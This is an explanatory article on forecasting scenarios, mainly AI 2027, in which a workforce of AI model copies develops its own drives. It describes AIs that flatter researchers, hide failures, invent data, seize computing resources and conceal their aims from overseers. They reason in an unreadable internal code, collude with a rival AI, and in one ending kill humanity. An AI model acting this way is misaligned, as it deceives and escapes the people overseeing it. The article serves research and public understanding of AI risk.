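# Forecasting scenarios in which workforces of AI copies develop drives of their own

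## What these scenarios are and the terms they use

Several forecasters and AI safety researchers have published detailed stories about how people might lose control of advanced AI, and a number of these stories share the same situation. An AI company trains a single very capable model, then runs hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once to take over its human researchers' job of building better AI. Training has left the model with tendencies to succeed, learn and gain resources, which nobody at the company chose. Every copy has these tendencies because every copy is the same model. Over some months the copies come to work as an organisation inside the company, and that organisation eventually works for itself rather than for the company.

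The best-known of these scenarios is *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It is set at a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By June 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has 250,000 copies of its model writing and testing code, and *AI 2027* describes these copies as a giant corporation of AIs inside the human one.

### How a language model becomes a worker

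A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, developers feed the network roughly an internet's worth of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that early on, the network has reflexes more than goals, such as outputting "you" after "Pleased to meet". Later, predicting well takes knowledge and the ability to write like many different people. For example, knowing some chemistry and being able to write like a chemist help the network predict how a chemist's paragraph ends.

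A network in that state continues text, but the company wants one that answers requests, so the developers train it further on examples of good responses. One common method is to give the model a written introduction to a conversation with a helpful, honest and harmless chatbot, collect the conversations it produces, and train it on them with the introduction removed. The model then behaves as if the introduction were always there.

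OpenBrain's researchers write down what they want from the model in a *Spec*, a statement of the goals and rules it should follow. (The word is OpenAI's; Anthropic calls its own document a constitution.) The website for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* explains that a company can train a model on the Spec and watch how it behaves, but has no way to check whether the model absorbed the Spec as intended. Parents have the same problem when they leave a babysitter a note that says no sweets and bed by eight. They would come home to a tidy house and a sleeping child if the sitter had followed the note, but also if the sitter had handed out sweets until ten and then cleaned up.

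The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, training in which behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. The model reads the code, runs a command, reads the output, edits a line, runs the tests, and keeps going for dozens or thousands of steps. An automatic check scores the attempt, and the training software changes the weights to favour whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts. Nobody has to show the model the right steps. After enough of this training, a model can work on an assignment alone for a long time, and people in the field call such a system an *agent*. AI 2027 calls this stage *agency training*. In its scenario, the tasks range from video games to research, and by spring 2027 they include research challenges that a thousand copies of the model must tackle together, with higher scores for more impressive results.

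### Why copies are cheap

Training a model takes a huge amount of computation, but it only has to be done once. AI 2027 estimates that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and in the scenario OpenBrain builds datacentres for a model that needs 10<sup>28</sup>. Training produces a file of weights. AI 2027 puts the file for one of OpenBrain's models at about three terabytes, which would fit on a household hard drive. To start another copy, the company loads the same file onto another set of chips, without repeating the training.

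Each running copy uses computing power, so the supply of chips limits how many can run. In June 2027 of the story, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies and 25% on their experiments. At that rate, all of its chips together could run about four million copies. OpenBrain can also run fewer copies that think faster, or more copies that think more slowly.

The copies share the same weights and differ only in their instructions and what they hold in memory. If training has put an unwanted tendency into the weights, the company's entire research staff has it. A workforce of 250,000 people would have varied characters, and some of them would object to a bad plan or report it.

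### Drives, goals and the collective

AI 2027 calls such a learned tendency a *drive*. In its example, an agent that understands its task clearly is more likely to complete it, so over many rounds of training the model acquires a drive to understand its tasks clearly. It also suggests that drives towards effectiveness, knowledge, and presenting results in the best light might form in the same way. A drive in this sense carries over to situations other than those in which it was learned. People acquire such drives too, as when a former waiter stacks the plates at a friend's dinner party without thinking.

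Kokotajlo and colleagues try to stay out of the separate dispute over whether a network "wants" or "understands" anything in the human sense. They invite readers to read "understands" as "behaves as if it understands". They also concede that their account of a network's inner workings is speculation, since nobody can inspect a network and find a list of its drives.

An *instrumental goal* is something wanted because it helps to get something else, and a *terminal goal* is something wanted for its own sake. A woman saves up for a train ticket in order to see her sister. The money is instrumental, the visit terminal. (The line can move. Someone who saves for years may find that she now likes watching the balance grow and has stopped booking trains, and the authors of AI 2027 expect a similar slide in their AIs.)

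*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with different terminal goals will seek many of the same instrumental ones. One person may want to open a bakery, another to learn the violin and a third to sail to Norway, but all three could use money, free time and good health. Applied to AI, the claim is that knowledge, resources and survival help with almost any goal, so an AI would have reason to seek them whatever else it wanted. Even a drive that sounds harmless, such as wanting only to finish its research, is therefore a concern in these scenarios, because it could give a model reason to seek more chips.

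The *collective* is the body of copies working together inside the company. AI 2027 calls it a "corporation within a corporation". An organisation can have aims that none of its members holds very strongly. A department store, for example, can stay open for a century, defend its lease and buy out its rivals, even though no clerk has worked there for more than ten years and most would leave for a better job. AI 2027 relies on this idea in its scenario, where individual copies do not mind shutdown but the collective works to preserve itself.

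### What kind of forecast this is

A *scenario forecast* is a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future, meant to be plausible and checkable. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote one main line of events, dated it by month, and said their goal was predictive accuracy. Governments usually write a different kind of scenario. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to a take-off, built by combining six large uncertainties in different ways. It calls them tools for testing policy and "not predictions", and does not assess how likely each one is.

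That does not mean they thought the whole story likely. In an interview on the research podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the aim was to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Each detail a writer adds makes the complete story less probable, and choosing the most likely event at every step does not solve the problem. Lifland's example is a shock with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include such a shock, yet if the months are independent, it has about a two-in-three chance of happening at least once in three years. He thinks AI 2027 probably erred in this direction and has too few wild events.

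The team tried to write what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as timing, misalignment (AIs having aims other than the intended ones) and how far governments get involved. They filled in the rest, including the AIs' exact goals, knowing that any particular version was improbable. Lifland recalled giving a probability of maybe 10% or 20% to the story's version, in which the AIs come to want instrumentally convergent things for their own sake. A reader can therefore doubt that AIs would end up with exactly these drives without disagreeing with the team.

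The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues for writing scenarios in detail because repeatedly asking "what happens next?" exposes gaps that an abstract argument can hide. It also lists drawbacks. A story does not show which parts its writers are sure of, and readers don't want to be told that the United States nationalises the industry "with 38% probability". People also tend to overrate the chances of a future they have pictured in detail, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic.

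### How five people wrote AI 2027

In 2021 Kokotajlo published a shorter story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which covered the years to 2026 and held up well. OpenAI hired him a year later, after which he could say little in public. As Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo broke with OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, to write the sequel. Lifland had already started a draft early that year, with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of the year. Dean worked part-time on the computing and security forecasts, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them readable.

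The AI Futures Project team wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. More than 100 people gave feedback, and the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which participants play companies and governments. The games start in April 2027 of the story because, according to the project's *About Us*, that is the last point that feels to the team anywhere close to a robust prediction. The adversarial collective appears five months after that point, in September.

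Only some of the numerical forecasts published alongside the story came before it. The team did most of the work on computing power early and used it in the story. For the AIs' goals, they wrote out a set of hypotheses and then put the one they thought most likely into the story. The forecasts of dates and of the speed of progress came late. Lifland said on AXRP that they mostly explain reasoning the team already had, because moving the story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting.

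The story forks in autumn 2027. In the ending the authors wrote first, OpenBrain races on and the AIs take over. In the other, it slows down and people stay in charge. They found the race ending more plausible. They added the second partly to work out what success would take, and partly because a single ending might have made them seem more certain than they were. They also tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but could not make one seem realistic.

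The title *AI 2027* has caused confusion. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website saying that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do all the intellectual work people do), and that their medians were later. A median here is the year by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. It can be much later than the most likely year if the forecaster thinks AGI could take far longer. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the April 2025 medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the authors' own estimate that events have since moved at about 70–90% of the story's pace.

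### The other main stories

- **July 2022.** Ajeya Cotra, *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover*: one company trains one model on a wide range of tasks and sets many copies of it to do research.
- **February 2025.** Joshua Clymer, *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*: a short takeover story, which the AI Futures Project later cited as good enough to meet the bar for its $2,500 prize for alternative scenarios.
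- **September 2025.** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: a book arguing against building superintelligence, with a story about an AI named Sable in the middle.
- **January 2026.** Steven Veld, in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026): OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, each only a month behind.
- **July 2026.** Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*: the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, which the authors offer as a recommendation and not as a prediction.

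### Where readers divide

Some readers doubt the drives would form at all. Training on tasks might instead produce a model that mostly follows its Spec, one that aims at the training score itself, or one with no consistent aims across situations.

Others accept that the copies would develop drives but doubt that they would act together. Copies with the same weights need not share a plan, and those with different instructions and memories might work at cross purposes or report on each other. The company would then have a quarter of a million workers with the same bad habit, which is serious, but its managers would still have some means of dealing with it. It is also possible that the copies would act together and stay obedient. They would then make a very powerful organisation, and the danger would come from whoever gave the orders. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* treats that outcome as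 a grave risk in its own right in its introduction.

The remaining dispute is over speed. AI 2027 measures it with an *AI R&D progress multiplier*, the number of times faster AI methods improve with AI help than they would with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes a week and a half's worth of progress in one week, even after accounting for time spent waiting for experiments. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026 and at about 50 in September 2027, when a year's worth of progress in methods takes a week. At a much lower multiplier, the same drives and collective could still appear, but the people at the company would have years to notice them.

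## How AI 2027 tells the story

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows five models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each of which helps to build the next. The drives begin as habits that most employers would welcome. By Agent-4, they have become the aims of an organisation of 300,000 copies, which knows that OpenBrain wants something else.

| Model | In use from | Copies | Progress multiplier | Alignment |
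| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | No figure | 1.5, later 2 | No rating; flatters researchers |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Thousands | 3 | Mostly aligned |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000 at 30 times human speed | 4, rising to 25 by August | Misaligned, but not adversarial |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 at 50 times human speed | 50 | Adversarially misaligned |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | 400,000 | No figure | Serves Agent-4 |

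AI 2027 describes its story up to the end of 2026 as better grounded than the rest, because its authors could mostly extend existing trends that far. They think the progress described for 2027 could plausibly come up to about five times faster or slower. They describe their ratings for Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 as guesses. The ratings come from Appendix K, which the AI Futures Project's website prints as a box called "Alignment over time".

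### Agent-1 and Agent-2

Agent-1 has the mild drives already described, but only the drive to present its results well causes much trouble. It tells researchers what they want to hear, and in a few staged demonstrations it earns a better rating by hiding evidence that it failed at a task.

OpenBrain's alignment team, which tries to make the model's aims match the Spec, has the same problem as the parents with the babysitter. If Agent-1 has told the truth in every test, it may be committed to honesty, or it may be honest only because honesty has been rewarded so far. It may also have learned to be honest only about claims the testers can check.

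Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and never finishes training. OpenBrain updates its weights every day, using data that the previous day's version produced, and keeps adding video games, coding challenges and research tasks to its training. Agent-2 designs and runs experiments almost as well as the best people, but it is only as good as an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile at choosing which experiments are worth running. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped from the company, it might be able to install itself on other servers and keep running. AI 2027 adds that this finding is about Agent-2's abilities and doesn't show whether it would want to do this.

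In Appendix K, AI 2027 guesses that Agent-2 is mostly aligned, though it flatters people and repeats the company's line on any subject where the company has one. It also guesses that large organisations of Agent-2 copies don't work very well. In early 2027, each human researcher manages a team of AIs, and there is no collective that could pursue a shared aim, whatever drives the copies have learned.

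### Agent-3 learns to work in a crowd

Two breakthroughs in March 2027 produce Agent-3. One lets the model think without writing its thoughts down. The reasoning models of 2025 work through a hard problem by producing text and reading it back, which limits how much information they can carry from one step to the next. Each word-piece, drawn from a vocabulary of about 100,000, carries log<sub>2</sub>(100,000), or about 16.6, bits of information, while the signal inside the network consists of thousands of numbers. OpenBrain instead feeds that internal signal, which can carry over 1,000 times as much information, back into the model.

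*AI 2027* calls the result *neuralese*. It lets Agent-3 reason for longer, but people can no longer tell what Agent-3 is thinking by reading its notes. As far as its authors knew in April 2025, no leading company had used neuralese in its best models. *AI 2027* says the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if AIs are still reasoning in mostly faithful English when they begin to automate research.

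The other breakthrough is a training loop. OpenBrain uses a lot of computing power to get better answers than the model would normally give, for instance by having many copies work on a problem at length and keeping the best result. It then trains the model to reach answers of that quality quickly, and repeats the process with the improved model.

The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do as much programming as 50,000 of the world's best coders working at 30 times normal speed, but the progress multiplier is only about 4 because coding is just one part of research. OpenBrain therefore starts training Agent-3 in the skills it lacks, including large-scale coordination. Earlier training tasks gave the model some chips and instructions for an experiment. The new tasks give a thousand copies a few hundred chips, an internet connection, and research challenges to work on together.

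These tasks reward cooperation among copies and work that impresses the grader, even if the findings are false. Before its honesty training, Agent-3 uses the same statistical tricks as human scientists to make dull results look exciting, and sometimes invents data. Such incidents become less frequent as training goes on, but the safety team cannot tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. It passes the honesty tests on well-defined machine learning questions, where researchers can check the answers. On politics, it agrees with the person asking if it knows their views, and otherwise gives a middle-of-the-road answer.

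The people at OpenBrain disagree about what Agent-3 is after. Some think it is trying to follow instructions, others that it is seeking reinforcement, and they have no way to find out who is right. AI 2027 chooses one answer in Appendix K, describing Agent-3 as misaligned but not adversarial, meaning that it has absorbed the wrong aims but isn't plotting to achieve them. Like many people, it does its job without thinking much about what it wants in the long run.

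### How a means becomes an end

Appendix K also explains how the aims went wrong. AI 2027 calls this part "best-guess speculation" and says there is no consensus in the research literature on what goals early AGIs would have.

AI 2027 starts with the pretrained network, which it describes as harmless. Roughly, one part of the network produces the writing and another selects which author to imitate. The network has little knowledge of its own situation unless a prompt raises the subject.

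The next step is alignment training, after which the model always writes as one author, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant built by OpenBrain. AI 2027 supposes that this works, and that the model now has an identity and understands words such as "honest" about as well as people do.

The model then goes through agency training, in which its score depends mainly on completing the task. The identity sometimes lowers that score. For example, an honest report of a failed experiment may score lower than a flattering one. Whenever a small change in the weights makes the identity interfere less, the model scores better and training reinforces the change.

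Some of these changes distort the model's concepts. The model still classifies itself as honest, but its concept of lying no longer covers convenient wording or claims it is unsure of. If an experiment worked in three of five attempts, the model would report three out of five at the start of training, but later it would write that the method works.

Agency training also changes how the model trades off its goals. It is supposed to be helpful, harmless and honest, and these sometimes conflict. Under pressure to finish, it comes to accept lying when the task seems to need it, reasoning that honesty is only one of the three. AI 2027 supposes that the model would have rejected this reasoning before agency training began.

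The last change in AI 2027's account produces the new drives. Agency training teaches the model to pursue things that help with most tasks, such as information, resources and the good opinion of the people around it. At first it pursues them to be a better assistant, but later it pursues them for their own sake.

AI 2027 describes this step in general terms. For example, a copy of Agent-3 might have eight hours to find out why a small neural network keeps failing during training, while sharing a pool of chips with other copies. In some attempts, it starts by finding idle chips and claiming them. It can then run forty experiments instead of ten, so it finds the fault more often. Those attempts score higher, so training makes Agent-3 more likely to claim chips.

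At this stage, the copy has a reason for its habit of seeking more chips. The user wants a reliable answer, more experiments will make the answer more reliable, and more experiments need more chips. Getting chips is an instrumental goal. If the user only wanted a quick guess, or if another team needed the chips more, the copy would conclude by the same reasoning that it should leave them alone.

But the reasoning uses computing power on every task, and it nearly always reaches the same conclusion. Occasionally it leads the copy to give up the chips, which lowers its score. The training software compares only scores, so it favours versions of the model that claim the chips straight away, and after enough tasks the reasoning hardly ever takes place. The copy now takes spare chips because they are available, without checking whether they help anyone. AI 2027 would call this a terminal goal in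 effect.

Probably nobody at OpenBrain would notice the difference, because the old version and the new one both claim the chips on a normal research task. They behave differently only when the chips are useless. If someone asked for a two-page summary of a meeting, both would write it, but the new version might claim a few hundred chips first.

The example also shows that the account holds only if taking chips helps in nearly all of the training tasks. If OpenBrain regularly set tasks in which a copy lost points for taking chips that others needed, the reasoning would be worth doing and training would be less likely to remove it. OpenBrain's tasks mostly reward results, so the drive survives. The authors say that their list of distortions is probably incomplete. For a fuller account of how the search for power might become an end in itself, they refer readers to Alex Turner, a researcher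 at Google DeepMind.

*AI 2027* adds that, by this point, further training arguably does Agent-3 little good. Once a model has learned what its trainers like to see, more training may improve its behaviour in front of them without changing its aims, just as a teenager who has learned to nod through his parents' lectures on politics does not change his opinions when the lectures get longer.

### What Agent-4 wants

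OpenBrain relies on Agent-3 to help align Agent-4, and the copies of Agent-3 do more or less try to make their successor follow the Spec. They fail for some of the same reasons the human staff did. They can't judge well enough whether an alignment method has worked, and the people in charge won't accept a less capable model for the sake of a safer one. In the notes to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that Agent-3 has had a lot of practice making AI more capable but hardly any aligning it, and that it has absorbed the company's optimistic view of the risks.

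Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3. OpenBrain then trains it for much longer in huge simulated companies, staffed entirely by Agent-4 copies, that work on long and difficult projects. Copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 grade the results and the staff's conduct. Agent-3 soon cannot follow Agent-4's neuralese, so OpenBrain has to hope that Agent-4 can oversee itself. This fails, though Kokotajlo and Lifland allow that a more careful arrangement might have worked.

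The authors divide the resulting drives into two groups. The central ones come directly from the work:

- write code that works
- find problems quickly
- make the code run faster
- budget computing power and other scarce resources well

The more implicit drives are to gain knowledge, be curious and gain power. Training reinforces these drives even if no task requires them, because they help with many different tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, and they point out that in technical work this may amount to getting some extra chips. The copy that claims idle chips is already seeking power in this sense. The two suggest that the drive might later carry over to non-technical settings, where it would look more like what people usually call seeking power.

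Agent-4 treats everything else as an annoying constraint. AI 2027 compares it to a chief executive who wants profits and obeys regulations only as far as he must. AI 2027 also presents a guess that the collective gives essentially no weight to what people want, much as most people give none to the preferences of insects. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are unsure about this in particular, and think it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care at least somewhat about people's well-being. The guess matters a good deal to the race ending, in which people die because they are in the way.

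### The corporation within the corporation

By June 2027, the Agent-3 copies that still make up OpenBrain's AI workforce already form a company within it, with its own divisions and managers. It can also copy and merge its staff, which no human company can do. People still give high-level feedback, and research would slow by half without them. But when a researcher suggests an idea, the AIs often reply with a report showing that they tested it three weeks ago and it didn't look promising.

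In September, Agent-4 takes over the work. Its 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people, so each does about 50 weeks of human thinking in a week, hence the line "a year passes every week." Together, the copies do roughly 300,000 person-years of thinking a week.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also write that the collective lives through about a decade of history in two months. Two months would be a little over eight years at 50 times human speed, and ten years at 60 times, the speed at which the copies run in the race ending. At either speed, ideas have time to spread among the copies and change as they spread, so the organisation might come to hold beliefs or values it did not start with.

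The progress multiplier is also about 50 at this point, but it is separate from the copies' thinking speed. The extra thinking would speed up progress far more than 50-fold if the copies didn't have to wait for experiments, which need scarce chips.

OpenBrain's staff now relate to the AIs roughly as a board of directors relates to its company. They say "Agent-4 thinks that" when they mean all the copies collectively. AI 2027 does the same, and Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this by arguing that the copies are much more alike than the members of any human organisation and have far fewer internal factions.

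AI 2027 gives the example of a single copy's indifference to being shut down. Copies start and stop all the time during research, and one that resisted would slow the work. The collective, however, does try to preserve itself and to gain influence and resources, and so do medium-sized divisions within it.

AI 2027 gives two reasons why a collective of AI copies could develop drives of its own, both familiar from companies, bureaucracies and charities. First, survival and influence help the collective get everything else it wants, which is instrumental convergence applied to an organisation. Second, groups that don't look after themselves tend to lose out to groups that do. For example, two teams of copies might have a claim on the same chips. If one argues for its budget every week and the other accepts whatever it gets, then after a year of the collective's time the first team will be larger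 and the second may no longer exist, even if no copy in either team ever cared about survival.

The second reason is in slight tension with the claim about factions, because teams can only outcompete each other if they are rivals to some degree, and rivalry between teams is how factions usually start. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't contradict themselves, since they claim only that Agent-4 has *fewer* factions than a human organisation. But their argument works only if there is enough competition to favour the teams that look after themselves, and not so much that the collective stops acting as one.

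### OpenBrain finds out

Agent-4 is the first adversarial model in the story. The collective of Agent-4 copies understands that its aims differ from OpenBrain's, and it works against the company to achieve them. Most of the time its behavior looks like ordinary work, because training has left Agent-4 with an impulse to tackle any problem it receives, and because OpenBrain would notice and retrain it if it stopped being useful.

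Agent-4 also makes no attempt to escape. It will get to design Agent-5 as long as the company trusts it, and it plans to give Agent-5 aims that suit Agent-4. Kokotajlo and Lifland think such an AI would lose more than it gained by escaping, but they list reasons why they might be wrong. For example, shaping a successor could be hard, and copies outside the datacentre could act without waiting for human approval.

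Agent-4 conceals its aims, but some test results look odd, and probes that track activity inside the network suggest that copies are thinking about deception and AI takeover while they work on unrelated things. These signs aren't proof, because the probes also give false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company in the story, is only two months behind. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it very plausible that a real company would not have caught the model at all.

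In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee with the company, and the committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story branches at the committee's vote, which is 6 to 4. The authors write that from about this point they are guessing at the strategy of AIs that are better than the best people in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

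### The race ending

Here the committee votes to carry on. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 becomes more careful.

Agent-4 now has the same problem OpenBrain had, which is how to build a successor that shares its aims. It isn't sure what those aims are, because its many drives often conflict and it doesn't know which it would still endorse after reflection. But it has strong drives to learn, grow and keep producing impressive research, and it could do far more of all three with the whole world's resources.

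Agent-4 puts off the question of what it wants. Its own drives are muddled, but it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. In practice this means gathering power and resources and removing threats, so that the Agent-4 collective can keep growing in whatever way it later decides it wants. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare Agent-4 to an adult who grew up in a religion and no longer believes in it, with the Spec as the religion's commandments. In this analogy, Agent-5 is that person's child, raised without the religion.

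Agent-5 starts work inside OpenBrain in November 2027. By then Agent-4 has learned how its own network operates and rewritten much of it as readable, if very long, computer code. The 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share one memory and behave almost as a single mind. They win the trust of the Oversight Committee and then of the government, mainly by giving excellent advice. AI 2027 says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

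By mid-2028 the collective has run for another half-year at 200 times human speed, the equivalent of 100 years at human speed. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public and the economy booms. On the advice of their AIs, the United States and China both build up huge robot industries and new weapons.

China's model is also misaligned, and the two AIs agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 they propose a peace deal in which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. Both governments accept, but Consensus-1 actually serves the two AIs that designed it. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons to free the land they live on for its factories.

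Earth ends up covered with datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders that produce impressive research. The AI has also bred human-like creatures to sit in offices all day, look at readouts and approve of everything, because they satisfy some of Agent-4's drives. Agent-4 spent much of its training doing research and impressing whatever was grading it. It still does both, although nobody uses the research any more and the graders exist only to be pleased.

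### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down. Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies share, so they have to write to each other in English on Slack. The copies can no longer coordinate easily, but they may still have the same aims, which OpenBrain leaves for later.

The company then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, increasing its expertise about fivefold. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The copies cannot coordinate their stories, so their answers contradict each other. The investigation reveals that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to understand the inside of a neural network, and that it hid this from OpenBrain because it meant to use the knowledge to shape Agent-5. The company's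 leaders now have enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and they bring back Agent-3 and other older models.

OpenBrain's next model, Safer-1, starts from Agent-2's pretraining but reasons in English instead of neuralese, and the company avoids training that reasoning to look good. This makes it less capable than Agent-4, with a progress multiplier of about 20 compared with the 70 Agent-4 had reached. Safer-1 is still misaligned because it learns from largely the same tasks as Agent-4, which still reward deception and the pursuit of power. AI 2027 thus presents readable reasoning as a way for researchers to see the drives, not to prevent them.

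The alignment team trains one misaligned model after another, reads each model's reasoning, compares it with the Spec and changes the training. By January 2028 it has a method that rewards models for having the right goals rather than appearing to have them. This produces Safer-2, the first model in the story that is aligned and whose reasoning is easy to read. Safer-2 helps build Safer-3, which designs Safer-4, a model far more intelligent than any human. By then the AIs are writing most of the safety tests themselves, and the team worries that it may have missed something.

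In the main text of AI 2027, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down before Safer-1 appears. Kokotajlo and Lifland say, however, that the company trained Safer-1 with Agent-4's help, because research was moving too fast for people to keep up and the staff thought they could control Agent-4. If so, an AI that had been working against the company helped build its own replacement.

In China, DeepCent's model turns out much like Agent-4. It wants power, computing resources and the kinds of information that once helped it with its training tasks, and it has no interest in China. It secretly offers to betray the country to Safer-4 in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, and the two AIs design a treaty that both governments sign. People survive, grow rich and begin to settle the solar system.

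The AIs in this ending obey the Oversight Committee, a group of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials, including the President. AI 2027 does not recommend this path. It supports OpenBrain's decision to slow down but rejects many of the other choices that people make in both endings.

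## Why the authors of AI 2027 expected drives rather than obedience

In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) explains why he and his co-authors did not have Agent-3 follow its Spec in the scenario. Obedience is the simplest prediction, because OpenBrain wants it, trains Agent-3 on the Spec and tests whether it complies. Kokotajlo lists six kinds of goal that Agent-3 might end up with, argues for and against each, and gives the odds that three of the scenario's authors assign. He uses "goals" broadly for whatever best describes the model's behaviour, including principles such as keeping promises as well as results the model tries to bring about.

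### The training that the argument assumes

Kokotajlo assumes that OpenBrain devotes about 95% of its research effort and experimental computing power to making its AIs better at tasks such as coding, using computers and doing research, and only a little to alignment. The Spec matters for a small portion of training tasks, mostly ones that resemble chatbot conversations or involve harmful requests, and often has little bearing on ordinary research work.

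This makes it plausible that training will push the model much more strongly toward success than toward obedience, but it doesn't show that the model will end up disobedient. The 95% measures where staff and chips go, not how often following the Spec lowers the model's score. If an honest report of a failed experiment scored as well as a flattering one, any amount of training on experiments could leave the model's honesty unchanged. The argument therefore also depends on frequent conflicts between the Spec and the score.

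Kokotajlo expects those conflicts to come from the scoring, which is almost entirely automatic. Programs check the answers on some tasks, and AI graders judge the rest. The graders reward what looks honest or helpful, so the model can learn to exploit any mistake they make repeatedly. When Kokotajlo posted an earlier version of the document, *What goals will AIs have?*, on LessWrong, one reader cited research on imperfect scoring and tentatively concluded that a model would exploit most of the errors if over 90% of training computation went into rewarding outcomes.

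Automatic scoring can also be accurate, and a good set of tests may assess a program better than a tired engineer would. The argument holds only if the scoring errors are regular enough for a model to learn and nobody corrects them.

Such errors seem most likely with honesty, because a grader can usually tell whether a program works but often can't tell whether the model believes its own report. In Appendix K, the AI Futures Project guesses that Agent-3 ends up honest only about things the training process can verify. That guess follows fairly directly from the assumption, but a drive to collect chips follows only if the training tasks also reward collecting chips.

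Kokotajlo also makes two assumptions about Agent-3's abilities. It understands human concepts at least as well as people do, so he is not predicting that it will misread its instructions. It can also work alone for weeks, although only a tiny part of its training consists of tasks that long. Much of its work at OpenBrain is therefore unlike anything it was scored on in training, and those scores alone don't determine how it will behave there.

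### The Spec, and what its writers meant

Training can work against the simplest outcome, in which Agent-3 does what the Spec says. OpenBrain is trying to achieve this outcome, and some of the graders read the Spec when they score an attempt. But Kokotajlo counts a model as following the Spec only if it does so even when breaking the Spec would score higher. Each time the model gives up points this way, training pushes its weights towards not doing it again.

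Agent-3 might instead do what the Spec's writers meant, even where the text says something else. Kokotajlo compares the Spec to a legal code. Most legal codes are longer than any Spec, yet judges still disagree in good faith about what the law requires in new situations. A model able to replace OpenBrain's researchers could probably tell when following the Spec literally would lead to something its writers never wanted.

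Knowing what its developers intended would not necessarily make the model care. People often knowingly do things their parents and bosses didn't intend. It is also unclear whose intentions would count, since hundreds of employees work on the project. The graders work from the Spec, and the staff's hopes for the model affect its training only occasionally.

The third possibility is a distorted version of the Spec or of the intentions behind it. Some parts might survive training better than others. The model loses almost nothing by following a rule against threatening users, but if it follows a rule against helping with unethical schemes, it loses points whenever it refuses a task that the graders wanted done. Thinking about whether to refuse also takes time.

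Or Agent-3 might keep the whole Spec but interpret it more conveniently. Suppose the Spec tells Agent-3 to act in the best interests of humanity, and Agent-3 concludes that humanity would be better off if AI development slowed down. If it stopped work to complain, OpenBrain's staff would probably treat the complaint as a bug and keep training. They could leave such cases out of the training data, but Kokotajlo thinks training would still favour versions of the model that reached a different conclusion. Agent-3 might come to sincerely believe that the best thing it can do for humanity is to finish its work for OpenBrain.

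Kokotajlo's main doubt about this outcome is that a model whose aims have drifted may have no reason to keep thinking in the Spec's terms.

### Reward, proxies and everything else

A model might also aim for a high score, a possibility Ajeya Cotra took seriously in her 2022 story. Kokotajlo distinguishes wanting reinforcement itself from wanting to do whatever would have earned it in training. The difference matters once training has stopped, or if the model can edit the program that scores it. The argument for expecting models to seek reward is that a model with any other aim will sometimes score lower than one that cares only about its score, and training will then change it.

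Kokotajlo gives several reasons for doubt. Conflicts between the score and the model's other aims might never come up in training or be too rare to matter. Few people are obsessed with their own brain's reward system, apart from drug addicts and some determined egoists. A competent safety team could catch a reward-seeker by offering it a high score for something that plainly breaks the Spec. It is also hard to predict what such a model would do where nobody could be scoring it.

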